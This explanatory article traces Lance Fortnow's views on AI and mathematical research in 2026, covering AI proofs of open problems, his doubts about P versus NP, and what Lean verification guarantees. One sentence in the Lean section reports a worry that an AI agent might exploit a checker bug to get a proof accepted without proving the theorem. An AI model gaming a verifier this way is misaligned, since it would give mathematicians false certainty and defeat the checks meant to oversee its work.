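# Lance Fortnow on large language models and the future of mathematical research

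## Who Lance Fortnow is and how his expectations of AI changed

Lance Fortnow is an American computer scientist who works in computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires. His 1989 doctoral thesis at MIT dealt with interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier of a statement by answering its questions. A year later he, László Babai and Carsten Lund proved MIP = NEXP, which establishes exactly how much a verifier can check when it questions several provers separately. He also wrote *The Golden Ticket*, a popular book on the P versus NP problem. He then spent many years in university administration, until he stepped down in 2025 as dean of computing at Illinois Tech in Chicago. In *Computational Depth* (2026), which he posted on January 9 during a visiting fellowship at Oxford, he announced that he was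 returning to research after thirteen years.

Fortnow started the blog *Computational Complexity* in 2002 and now shares it with Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. Each writes his own posts, and they also publish dialogues between "Lance" and "Bill". They introduced one from November 2026 as only loosely based on a real dinner conversation. Gasarch's posts are therefore not evidence of Fortnow's opinions, and the dialogues are only weak evidence of them.

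P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of searching for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a given list of 300 names takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most complexity theorists, including Fortnow, believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

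Mathematicians usually write proofs for other mathematicians and skip the steps that a trained reader can supply. In a formal proof, the author writes the theorem and every step in a language with fixed rules, such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Formalization means turning an ordinary proof into a formal one. The program checks the proof against the theorem as typed, so a person still has to make sure that the typed statement is the intended theorem.

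### Optiland, 2022

Checking a formal proof is quick, so finding one of reasonable length is a problem in NP, and if P = NP then a computer could find it efficiently. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (November 2026), Fortnow recalled a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, including P versus NP. The joke was that whoever proved P = NP would collect $7 million, since they could use it to solve the other six.

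P = NP would also undermine cryptography, because most codes depend on problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, and such problems would no longer exist. In his 2022 article in *Communications of the ACM*, "Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible", Fortnow argued that the world was heading towards "Optiland", where people get the good consequences of P = NP and keep their codes. For this, machine learning and other methods only have to do well on the problems people actually have, so no general algorithm is needed.

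He saw mathematics as one of the gaps in this picture. Machine learning at the time seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, and Fortnow suggested combining it with symbolic mathematical tools. His "dream task" was for an AI system to take one of his own research papers, fill in the details of its informal proofs and verify the result. Even though a human would already have found the proofs, he judged this to be "a long way" off.

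### January and February 2026

Fortnow used to give students an open problem from the early 1990s. It served as his own test of proof-finding, though he never set it up as one.

The problem concerns Boolean functions, which take *n* bits and return yes or no. A decision tree computes such a function by reading one bit at a time and choosing the next based on what it has read. Its depth is the most bits it ever has to read. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy had shown that if a low-degree polynomial approximates a Boolean function, a shallow decision tree computes it. This fails for ratios of two polynomials. A ratio of low-degree polynomials can approximate the majority function, which returns yes when more than half the bits are 1, but a decision tree for majority may have to read every bit. Fortnow asked Szegedy what happens if the ratio has to equal the function exactly. Szegedy liked the question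 enough to add it to the journal version of the paper.

The question stayed open for over three decades. In *Rational Functions Solved!* (January 14, 2026), Fortnow reported that Matt Kovacs-Deak, Daochen Wang and Rain Zimin Yang had answered it. If both polynomials have degree at most *d*, a decision tree of depth at most 2*d*⁴ computes the function. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the input, so for degree 2, reading 32 bits is enough whether the input has a hundred bits or a billion.

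The block sensitivity at an input is the number of separate blocks of bits such that flipping any one block changes the answer. Researchers usually study the input where this number is largest. The three authors' main idea was to study its smallest value, a minimum that most researchers had ignored. They proved that this minimum is at most twice the degree, and then used it to show that reading a small number of bits lowers the degree of the ratio.

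Fortnow said he had given the problem to every student who asked for one, "as well as every reasoning AI model I could get my hands on," and none of them solved it. (A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through long chains of steps before answering.) This was only one problem, and he did not list the models or publish their attempts. Still, it was a reasonable test, because no model could have looked up the answer, and people did solve it in January 2026.

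Four weeks later, a reader considering a career in mathematics wrote to ask Fortnow whether AI would make researchers useless. The same letter had apparently reached Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, who had told the *New York Times* that mathematics was quite "safe" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. Fortnow was more guarded in his reply, *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (February 12, 2026). He did not dispute Hairer's view of the present, but he thought the state of the art could change quickly. Only a few months earlier, he would have said that AI had yet to prove a new theorem, and that was no longer true.

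He then compared AI to "an early career graduate student" and said it was good at searching the literature, formalizing proofs, drafting papers, exploring known concepts and holding simple mathematical discussions. He sketched two extremes for its future. AI might never come up with new ideas, as Hairer suspected, or it might get so good that a conjecture it could not settle would not be worth a human's time. He guessed that the truth lay in between and that "we'll get there slower rather than faster." Even so, he wanted AI to find new concepts and novel proofs while he was still around to see them.

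The graduate-student comparison already seemed too low to some people that month. First Proof, a challenge that Fortnow called "too-early", gave entrants one week to have their models solve ten research-level questions. Mathematicians had picked questions that were unlikely to be in the training data. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, and compares this to finishing graduate school. Fortnow's comparison put AI at the start of a doctoral program and Quanta's put it at the end, but neither specified what AI would have to do to pass.

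### May to September 2026

On May 20 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős found in 1946 that a square grid gives slightly more than *n* such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε above zero, the count stays below a constant times *n* to the power 1 + ε. The model found a sequence of ever larger point sets that exceed this bound for one fixed ε.

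Gasarch explained the details in *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026). Erdős's grid corresponds to the simplest case of a construction from algebraic number theory, and the model replaced that case with more complicated number systems. The tools were old, but people in that area of geometry did not normally use them. A group of mathematicians that included Noga Alon and W. T. Gowers simplified the argument and got an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which Will Sawin then raised to 0.014114.

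The result was well beyond the student-level ability Fortnow had described in February, and it came 97 days after he had written "slower rather than faster". In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 10, 2026), he called the result impressive but argued against reading too much into it. He pointed out that for every proof by AI, people had tried hundreds of problems on AI without seeing progress. He also saw a "huge chasm" between Erdős's combinatorial conjectures and the Millennium problems. AI would keep improving, he wrote, "but there are limits." He made both points to argue that AI would not settle P versus NP, but they are also claims about AI and mathematics in general, and events soon tested them.

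Humans also solved hard problems that summer. Four mathematicians disproved Erdős's sum-product conjecture over the real numbers, mostly without AI, and a July 19 guest post on *Computational Complexity* described a fast parallel algorithm for matching problems that had resisted researchers for decades. The researchers found the algorithm themselves, then used AI to extend the idea to a broader setting. But the list of AI results grew faster. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge included among July's results a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture from Anthropic's model Fable, along with disproofs of the thirty-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and a 153-year-old conjecture of Maxwell's. By July 9 Fortnow was writing, in *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026), that AI was making computer scientists rethink how they do research, publish and teach.

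OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* on August 1. Each result resolved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one, and several fell in or near Fortnow's field. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that he was most excited by a new lower bound on the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. Another result concerned how players' chances in a quantum game change when they have to win many copies at once. Henry Yuen, who had worked on that problem himself, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof began where his own paper had stopped and got past the limits of his strategy. He thought operator theorists probably already knew its tricks "in some collective fashion", but he could not yet see why anyone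 would have thought to try them. A reader could take his account as support for Hairer's claim or as evidence against it.

Then, on September 8, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had solved a Millennium problem. The agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" in three dimensions, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A day later, in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Fortnow called the result "an incredible accomplishment to say the least."

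Ninety days had passed since his post about the chasm. In his defense, Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours before OpenAI's announcement about his own progress with Levent Alpöge on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. How OpenAI's work related to theirs was disputed, and Fortnow was still trying to understand the dispute. A commenter on his post argued that two decades of human work had made Navier–Stokes approachable, which is not true of P versus NP. That explains why Navier–Stokes was solved first. It also means that Millennium problems differ a great deal, so being on the list was never a strong reason to think a problem was out of reach.

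### October and November 2026

At the end of September Fortnow drafted a post about his own open questions, some of which, he wrote, people were continuing to solve with the help of AI. One was on page 40 of his thesis, where he had asked for an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step, relative to which several provers can convince a verifier of more than a single prover can. Two groups of researchers had now supplied one between them. Fortnow also noticed that a new paper on pseudorandomness by six other theorists contained what he needed to answer a question from the 1990s. He had Claude work out and write up the details because doing it himself would have taken a long time.

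That is the 2022 dream task without the verification. A human has the idea for a proof, and an AI system fills in the details.

Fortnow admitted that the draft had come to look quaint before he could publish it. On the evening of October 6, OpenAI released, by his count, 722 manuscripts (712 in a later post) on 372 major open problems. They included proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to an optimization problem, and of L = BPL, which means that random choices add no power to computation with very little memory. In *Open No More* (October 7, 2026), Fortnow wrote that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. Aaronson titled his post that day "The Mathocalypse", and Fortnow and Gasarch recorded a video about the release.

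Fortnow added the caveat that AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. On October 18, Gasarch reported that about 4,000 attempts had produced full or partial results on 372 families of problems. That is roughly ten failures for each success, whereas Fortnow had spoken in June of hundreds. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because his figure was loose and OpenAI chose its own problems, but so large a change in four months is hard to explain by the choice of problems alone. The rapid progress also affected Fortnow's blogging. On October 15 he published an explanation of why results in complexity theory are so hard to formalize, with a note that OpenAI had meanwhile released a Lean proof of L = BPL, "so maybe ignore this whole post?"

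After the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard NP problems are, was refuted later that month, Fortnow went back to his 2022 article. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, on November 4, he quoted the passage about the dream task and wrote that he had "failed to imagine" that within five years AI would find proofs as well as fill in their details. He had "given up predicting what AI will prove next". By the end of November there was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic had released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

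Fortnow's admission concedes slightly more to his critics than it needs to, because "a long way" in 2022 gave no date. He was wrong about the order of events, since he saw help with the details as the distant goal and did not include discovery at all. His 2026 expectations failed sooner. "Slower rather than faster" gave no date either, but no reading of it fits the eight months between February 12 and the October release.

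Fortnow's guess that AI would end up somewhere between Hairer's view and the opposite extreme is too broad to be wrong. Their views on new ideas are even harder to test, because neither he nor Hairer gave a criterion for what counts as new. On October 11, Gasarch singled out OpenAI's proof that at least six colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a color. Earlier work had searched for better finite graphs. The new proof used a weakened notion of measurable coloring to reach a conclusion about all colorings, and Gasarch called that step new. Someone on Hairer's side could reply that mathematicians had studied measurable colorings for years.

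Fortnow did not stop making predictions altogether. In the same post, he wrote that no version of the algorithm behind the October refutation would ever beat CDCL, the method that practical programs use to solve satisfiability problems. This prediction is easy to test. He also kept his belief that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI "won't come up with on its own." Since he has not said what makes a technique new, or how much human help AI could have and still count as working on its own, it is hard to see what evidence, short of a proof by a machine, could count against this belief.

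## Why Fortnow doubts that AI will settle P versus NP

Since the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026, Fortnow has considered P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. On December 3 he set out his position for new readers the proof had brought to *Computational Complexity*. He believes that P ≠ NP and that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", and he would be happy to be wrong about either. He wrote that AI had not changed these beliefs. He had made the same forecast in June, and on October 7 he wrote that none of OpenAI's new results brought P versus NP any closer to a solution.

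### What a proof would have to do

NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would prove P = NP because it would give fast algorithms for all of NP. To prove P ≠ NP, someone has to show that no fast algorithm can solve an NP-complete problem.

Fortnow's argument begins with the requirement that a proof of P ≠ NP rule out every fast method. In his June post on *Computational Complexity*, he borrowed an example from Gasarch. It represents a friendship network as a table of zeros and ones and computes the table's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that describe its structure. A hypothetical rule then says that the network contains *k* mutual friends whenever two eigenvalues at prime-numbered places in the list differ by more than 1/*k*. As Fortnow said, the rule doesn't work, but a computer can apply it quickly without searching for friends. A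 proof has to exclude this rule and infinitely many other methods that nobody has thought of.

In December he added neural networks. Running a trained network is a fast computation, so he expects a proof to show that no setting of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, lets a network find large groups of mutual friends. P ≠ NP requires slightly less, because it concerns single algorithms that work on inputs of every size. It could still be true if each size had its own good network, as long as nobody could compute the weights efficiently. Fortnow also points out that researchers can't explain why existing networks work so well, which he takes as a sign of how little anyone understands about computation.

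A reader of the June post objected that a proof can cover infinitely many algorithms and still be short. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop takes only a few lines. Another reader identified the real difficulty, replying that this result is easier to prove because it sets no time limit on the algorithms. The short proof uses diagonalization, which means assuming that a deciding algorithm exists and then building a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that this method can't settle P versus NP on its own. They found one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. An argument that only simulates other programs works just as well when every program can consult the same oracle, so it would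 have to give the same answer in both cases. Complexity theorists call this barrier relativization.

Fortnow's argument therefore rests mainly on the lack of other tools. He says simulation is the only known way to handle general polynomial-time algorithms, and that work on circuits, proof systems and algebraic geometry stalled far below their full power. He concluded that there was no viable approach, and in December he compared using language models on the problem to "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon", because too many stages lie in between. In June he had suggested two easier targets: simulating randomized polynomial-time algorithms without randomness in less than exponential time, and proving that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm. He predicted that people would fail at those too.

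Fortnow would prefer P = NP, provided that it came with an efficient algorithm. Such an algorithm could find proofs. Suppose a mathematician wants a formal proof of at most a million symbols. The question "Does a proof within this length exist that begins with these symbols?" is in NP, so the algorithm could answer it quickly. The mathematician could then build the proof one symbol at a time, trying each possible next symbol until the answer is yes. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, this takes at most 100 million questions. The joke about the seven Millennium Prizes is based on this reasoning.

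A fast algorithm for NP problems could find proofs only for theorems whose formal proofs have a manageable length, though these can still be very long. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the new Riemann proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The algorithm also has to be fast in practice, and Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use.

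Fortnow regards the loss of cryptography if P = NP as a short-term worry, because an efficient algorithm for NP problems would help optimize nearly everything, including the search for cures. AI already provides some of these benefits in what he calls Optiland. He writes that P = NP would speed this up "without the angst of LLMs that might rise up against us."

### The exponential-time hypothesis

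Two results from the autumn of 2026 looked like steps towards P versus NP, and Fortnow analyzed both. The first concerned 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three variables or their negations, and at least one of the three must be true. Trying every setting takes about 2^*n* steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*). In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes time 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*), apart from a polynomial factor, and also counts the solutions. Anthropic published its own refutation soon after.

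*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains a slightly slower method that OpenAI's paper also contains. If a formula splits into parts that share no variables, a computer can count the solutions of each part and multiply the counts. Hard formulas don't split this way, so the method adds an adjustable number *T* and rewires the clauses. At *T* = 0 the formula is the original one, and at certain other values it nearly splits into small groups. The computed total is a polynomial in *T*, so enough information from the values where it is easy to compute determines the total at *T* = 0.

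Their example has two clauses, "*x* or *y*" and "*y* or *z*". Five of the eight settings of the variables satisfy both. Suppose we replace *y* in the second clause with (1 − *T*)*y* + *Tz*. At *T* = 1 that clause contains only *z*, so the two clauses share no variables and we can count their solutions separately. Three settings of *x* and *y* satisfy the first clause and one setting of *z* satisfies the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is linear in *T* with slope −2, so at *T* = 0 it is 5, the correct count. At most values of *T* the total isn't a count of anything, which illustrates Fortnow's warning in June that algorithms need not "respect the semantics" of a search problem.

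The refutation shows that experts can be wrong about what algorithms cannot do, which should slightly lower anyone's confidence in P ≠ NP. It doesn't show that P = NP, because ETH was a stronger claim and the new running time is still far above every polynomial. Gasarch also gave a reason to find P ≠ NP more convincing than ETH, in notes that he wrote two years earlier and published on November 1. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP, and he knew of no comparable support for ETH.

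The saving is also very small. If the constant hidden in the bound is ignored and logarithms are taken to base 2, the new exponent is the *n* of brute force multiplied by log log *n* / √log *n*. This ratio is 1 at *n* = 65,536, so there is no saving. At one million it is about 0.97, which means 2^967,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000. At *n* = 2^100, far more variables than any computer could store, it is still about 0.66. Older algorithms for 3-SAT already run in about 2^(0.39*n*) steps, so by this estimate the new one would be slower than they are until *n* passed 2^500.

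The real constants are worse. Dias and Lima extracted them from the proof of OpenAI's best bound, for formulas in which the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables. That proof guarantees a gain over brute force only when the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

This explains Fortnow's prediction that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). A CDCL solver guesses some values and follows their consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. The solver can take exponential time in bad cases, but formulas from tasks such as checking computer chips often have enough structure for it to succeed. The new algorithm improves only the worst case, and only at input sizes that nobody will ever encounter.

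"Ever" also covers algorithms that nobody has found yet, and the evidence for that is more limited. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method for counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, so that it overtakes the best known algorithms at 2^420 clauses instead of about 2^33,858. Majdoddin also proved, in a simplified cost model, that a class of algorithms including Anthropic's can't gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so better constants alone won't make that approach practical. OpenAI's algorithm is outside this class, but Majdoddin estimates that its constant is between a hundred and ten thousand times too large.

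Fortnow also stressed that the new algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general. A computer can rewrite any of them as 3-SAT, but this adds variables. For Subset Sum, which asks whether some of *n* given numbers add up to a target, and Traveling Salesman, which asks for the shortest tour of *n* cities, the extra variables cancel the gain. The best algorithms still take about 2^(*n*/2) steps for Subset Sum and 2^*n* for Traveling Salesman. If a problem of size *n* needs *n* log *n* variables, the exponent becomes roughly *n* √log *n* log log *n*, which is larger than *n*. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies this obstacle in problems whose solutions must form a connected network, because the natural way to express connectedness uses about *n* log *n* variables.

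Faster algorithms for all of NP would require a 3-SAT algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than every fixed power of *n*, even *n*^0.01. The exponent in the October result eventually exceeds *n*^0.99. Gasarch has therefore suggested replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis, that for some *c* between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(*n*^*c*).

### VP ≠ VNP

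The second result, VP ≠ VNP, is closer to what a proof of P ≠ NP would need, because it shows that something is hard to compute. Anthropic released a proof on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. Fortnow called the result the most important of the year in computational complexity, at least for now.

It concerns two functions of a matrix. If a 2×2 matrix has *a* and *b* in its first row and *c* and *d* in its second, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, both functions combine all products that take one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. A 10×10 matrix has 3,628,800 such products. The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute, because they ensure that subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant.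 A computer can therefore turn most entries into zeros before it computes the products. The permanent lacks this property, and Leslie Valiant showed in the 1970s that computing it is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, even when every entry is 0 or 1.

Valiant also suggested studying the two functions with algebraic circuits, which build polynomials from variables and constants using only addition and multiplication. VP contains the polynomial families of polynomial degree that such circuits can compute in polynomially many steps. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of polynomials in VP. The determinant is in VP. The permanent is one of the hardest members of VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that no polynomial-size algebraic circuits compute it.

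Anthropic proved that the permanent of an *n*×*n* matrix needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log *n*)^(4/3)), where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. Since 2^(log *n*) = *n*, this bound is *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^(1/3), up to that constant. Ignoring the constant, the power is 3 at *n* = 2^27 and 10 at *n* = 2^1000, and it eventually exceeds any fixed *k*, so the bound outgrows every polynomial *n*^*k*. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, and the best known circuits have size about 2^*n*. The true size could lie anywhere between these bounds. Still, progress was fast. The bound for the permanent that had excited Aaronson in August was about *n*² log log *n*, barely more than the *n*² entries of the matrix.

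In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explained how Anthropic's proof works. It adapts the asymptotic spectrum, a theory Volker Strassen developed for comparing algebraic problems such as matrix multiplication, to split the proof into two cases. It uses an argument about matrix rank for one case and diagonalization for the other. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had started a long research program to separate the permanent from the determinant with algebraic geometry, as a first step towards P versus NP, but the new proof uses almost no algebraic geometry. This weakens one part of Fortnow's argument, since the best-known human plan was a poor guide to where a proof would come from. The proof also shows that diagonalization can still contribute to a separation when combined with other tools.

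Fortnow gave two reasons why the result doesn't separate P from NP. First, the corresponding statement about ordinary circuits, which work on bits with AND, OR and NOT, is that some function that counts the solutions of an NP problem has no polynomial-size circuits of depth about (log *n*)². This is weaker than the statement that NP has no polynomial-size circuits. Second, VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even the weaker statement, because algebraic circuits may be much less powerful than ordinary ones.

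Fortnow illustrated the difference with two similar-looking tasks. A computer can test whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes a nonzero polynomial by plugging in random numbers. If each variable takes a random value from 1 to 10,000, a nonzero polynomial of degree 100 equals zero for at most 1% of choices, so a few trials almost always settle the question. Deciding whether a simple logical formula can ever be true is NP-complete, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut. He concluded that P versus NP was still "far out of reach for man or machine."

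### How well the doubt holds up

Fortnow's record is a reason for caution, since AI solved a Millennium problem within three months of his June post. Others did no better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. At dinner the evening before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether the Riemann hypothesis would take AI several more years, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. But Fortnow also bases his forecast on a specific claim, that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

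The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best evidence against the second half of that claim. The conjecture concerns systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, modulo a large prime. Even if some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is NP-hard. Such proofs usually encode the answers to a hard problem with a lot of redundancy and then check the encoding at only a few places, so the choice of encoding matters a lot.

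The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release, she wrote to her husband, Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She then spent weeks studying it with other experts, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. In her lecture abstract (Aaronson 2026, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*), she still described the innovation as a new code construction, which she called "Hadamard with a noise test".

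Moshkovitz knew the old codes and had spent some seventeen years on the problem without finding this approach, though a skeptic could still call it a new combination of known parts because the Hadamard code is old. The model also seems to have worked largely on its own. Aaronson reported that OpenAI's results took an average of about three hours of heavy computation per solved problem. This makes it hard to argue that AI can't find new techniques at all, but it doesn't show that AI can find whatever P versus NP needs.

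Fortnow could have pointed to better evidence in August. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) observed that the most notable results from language models were mostly examples or counterexamples, that is, single objects with some property. He tentatively suggested that models do well when a problem can be solved by trying many fairly familiar ideas until one works, while humans are better at digging into a problem until they find a surprising argument. He noted that models could also prove difficult general theorems and that the line between a theorem and an example is often blurry, and he expected his observations to become outdated quickly. If the pattern had lasted, it would have been a reason to doubt that AI could prove P ≠ NP, because a proof has to cover every algorithm and finding one object isn't enough.

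VP ≠ VNP does not fit the pattern. It says that no small circuit computes the permanent, so the proof has to deal with all small circuits at once. Someone could recast the task as a search for one object, a quantity that is small for every small circuit and large for the permanent. Gowers had considered this kind of move in the proof that a sphere and a doughnut have different shapes. Mathematicians prove it by finding a quantity that distinguishes them, and he still counted the result as a theorem. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit the pattern either, nor does OpenAI's November proof that multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices with arithmetic circuits takes at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Gasarch wrote that he had never thought of a proven lower bound as a possibility. The ETH refutation does fit, since it consists of an algorithm. But by the end of November the pattern no longer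 gave Fortnow much support.

His argument about the difficulty of the problem itself is stronger. The November lower bounds concern algebraic circuits, and ordinary circuits remain much harder to analyze. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) explains that proving satisfiability needs circuits of more than polynomial size would separate P from NP. The same paper contains the first lower bound above linear size for E^NP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time with an oracle for NP. This class is thought to be vastly larger than NP, but the new bound is only about *n*√log *n*. There are also known barriers besides relativization. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that, if strong enough cryptography exists, a broad family of arguments about circuits cannot separate P from NP.

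Aaronson's view has moved more than Fortnow's. On October 7 he took comfort that P ≠ NP was missing from OpenAI's results, "surely not for lack of trying". P = BPP, which says that randomness doesn't help polynomial-time algorithms much, was also missing. Proving it would more than achieve the first of the easier targets Fortnow had set in June. By late November Aaronson was much less confident that P versus NP would remain unsolved. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *AI Cracking Hard Math Problems Is Only the Beginning* (2026) that, after OpenAI's new lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, he felt for the first time in his life that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

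Unlike Aaronson, who reported a feeling, Fortnow has named a specific obstacle, which is that no technique for the problem exists today. But his forecast covers the rest of his life. As recently as August, VP ≠ VNP also seemed to lack a workable approach, and the best lower bound for the permanent was barely above the size of the matrix. Fortnow has good reasons to think that P versus NP needs something new, but much weaker reasons to think that finding it will take decades.

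## Checking and reading proofs

OpenAI's refutation of ETH and Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP both came with Lean code, so complexity theorists had a reason to believe the results before studying the arguments. The strength of that reason depends on what Lean checks.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean translates a typed theorem and its proof into a basic logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the definitions, the axioms and the theorems it has already accepted. Authors rarely start from nothing because they can cite Mathlib, a shared library that had nearly 300,000 theorems by October, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

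The kernel can't check whether the typed theorem is the one the author had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the blog Xena, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone types Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*". Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample.

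That mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is worse. If the typed version covered only the exponent 4, Lean would accept a proof that Fermat knew. A theorem's name doesn't show what was proved either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis".

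Reading the statement can be a lot of work. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's code proves the theorem, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

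Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI had never said otherwise.

The kernel could also have a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short run of such bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several independently written checkers. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker that has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is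 consistent.

The Riemann hypothesis passed all of these tests within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib long before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines, two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. Any explanation of how the result could be wrong would now be far-fetched.

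None of this explains why the theorem is true. Fortnow learned this without a computer in 1985, when his advisor, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a handwritten draft of Johan Håstad's switching lemma, a result about the limits of shallow circuits. He recalled in October on the blog Computational Complexity that he worked until he felt he had checked every step. Sipser then asked for the intuition instead of the details, and Fortnow "had nothing". He understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

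### What Fortnow wanted from proofs

In Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (March 4, 2026), Fortnow wrote that a proof establishes that a theorem is true, and that without one there is only a conjecture. A proof also helps people understand why the theorem is true, and it can be beautiful. Failed proofs are useful too, because they suggest new conjectures. Fortnow's own theorems on trade-offs between time and memory came out of a failed attempt to separate NP from L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory.

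He saw that Lean could make the first purpose objective. A referee normally has to judge whether a proof has enough detail, and mathematicians usually accept a proof with small, fixable errors. But Lean excited him less, and he wrote, "I'm not sure what we gain by formalizing proofs besides certainty." He asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be any more true once someone had formalized it. He worried that the work would take time away from new theorems and that proofs would lose their beauty. He also asked whether a Lean-verified proof of P ≠ NP would satisfy readers who couldn't understand it.

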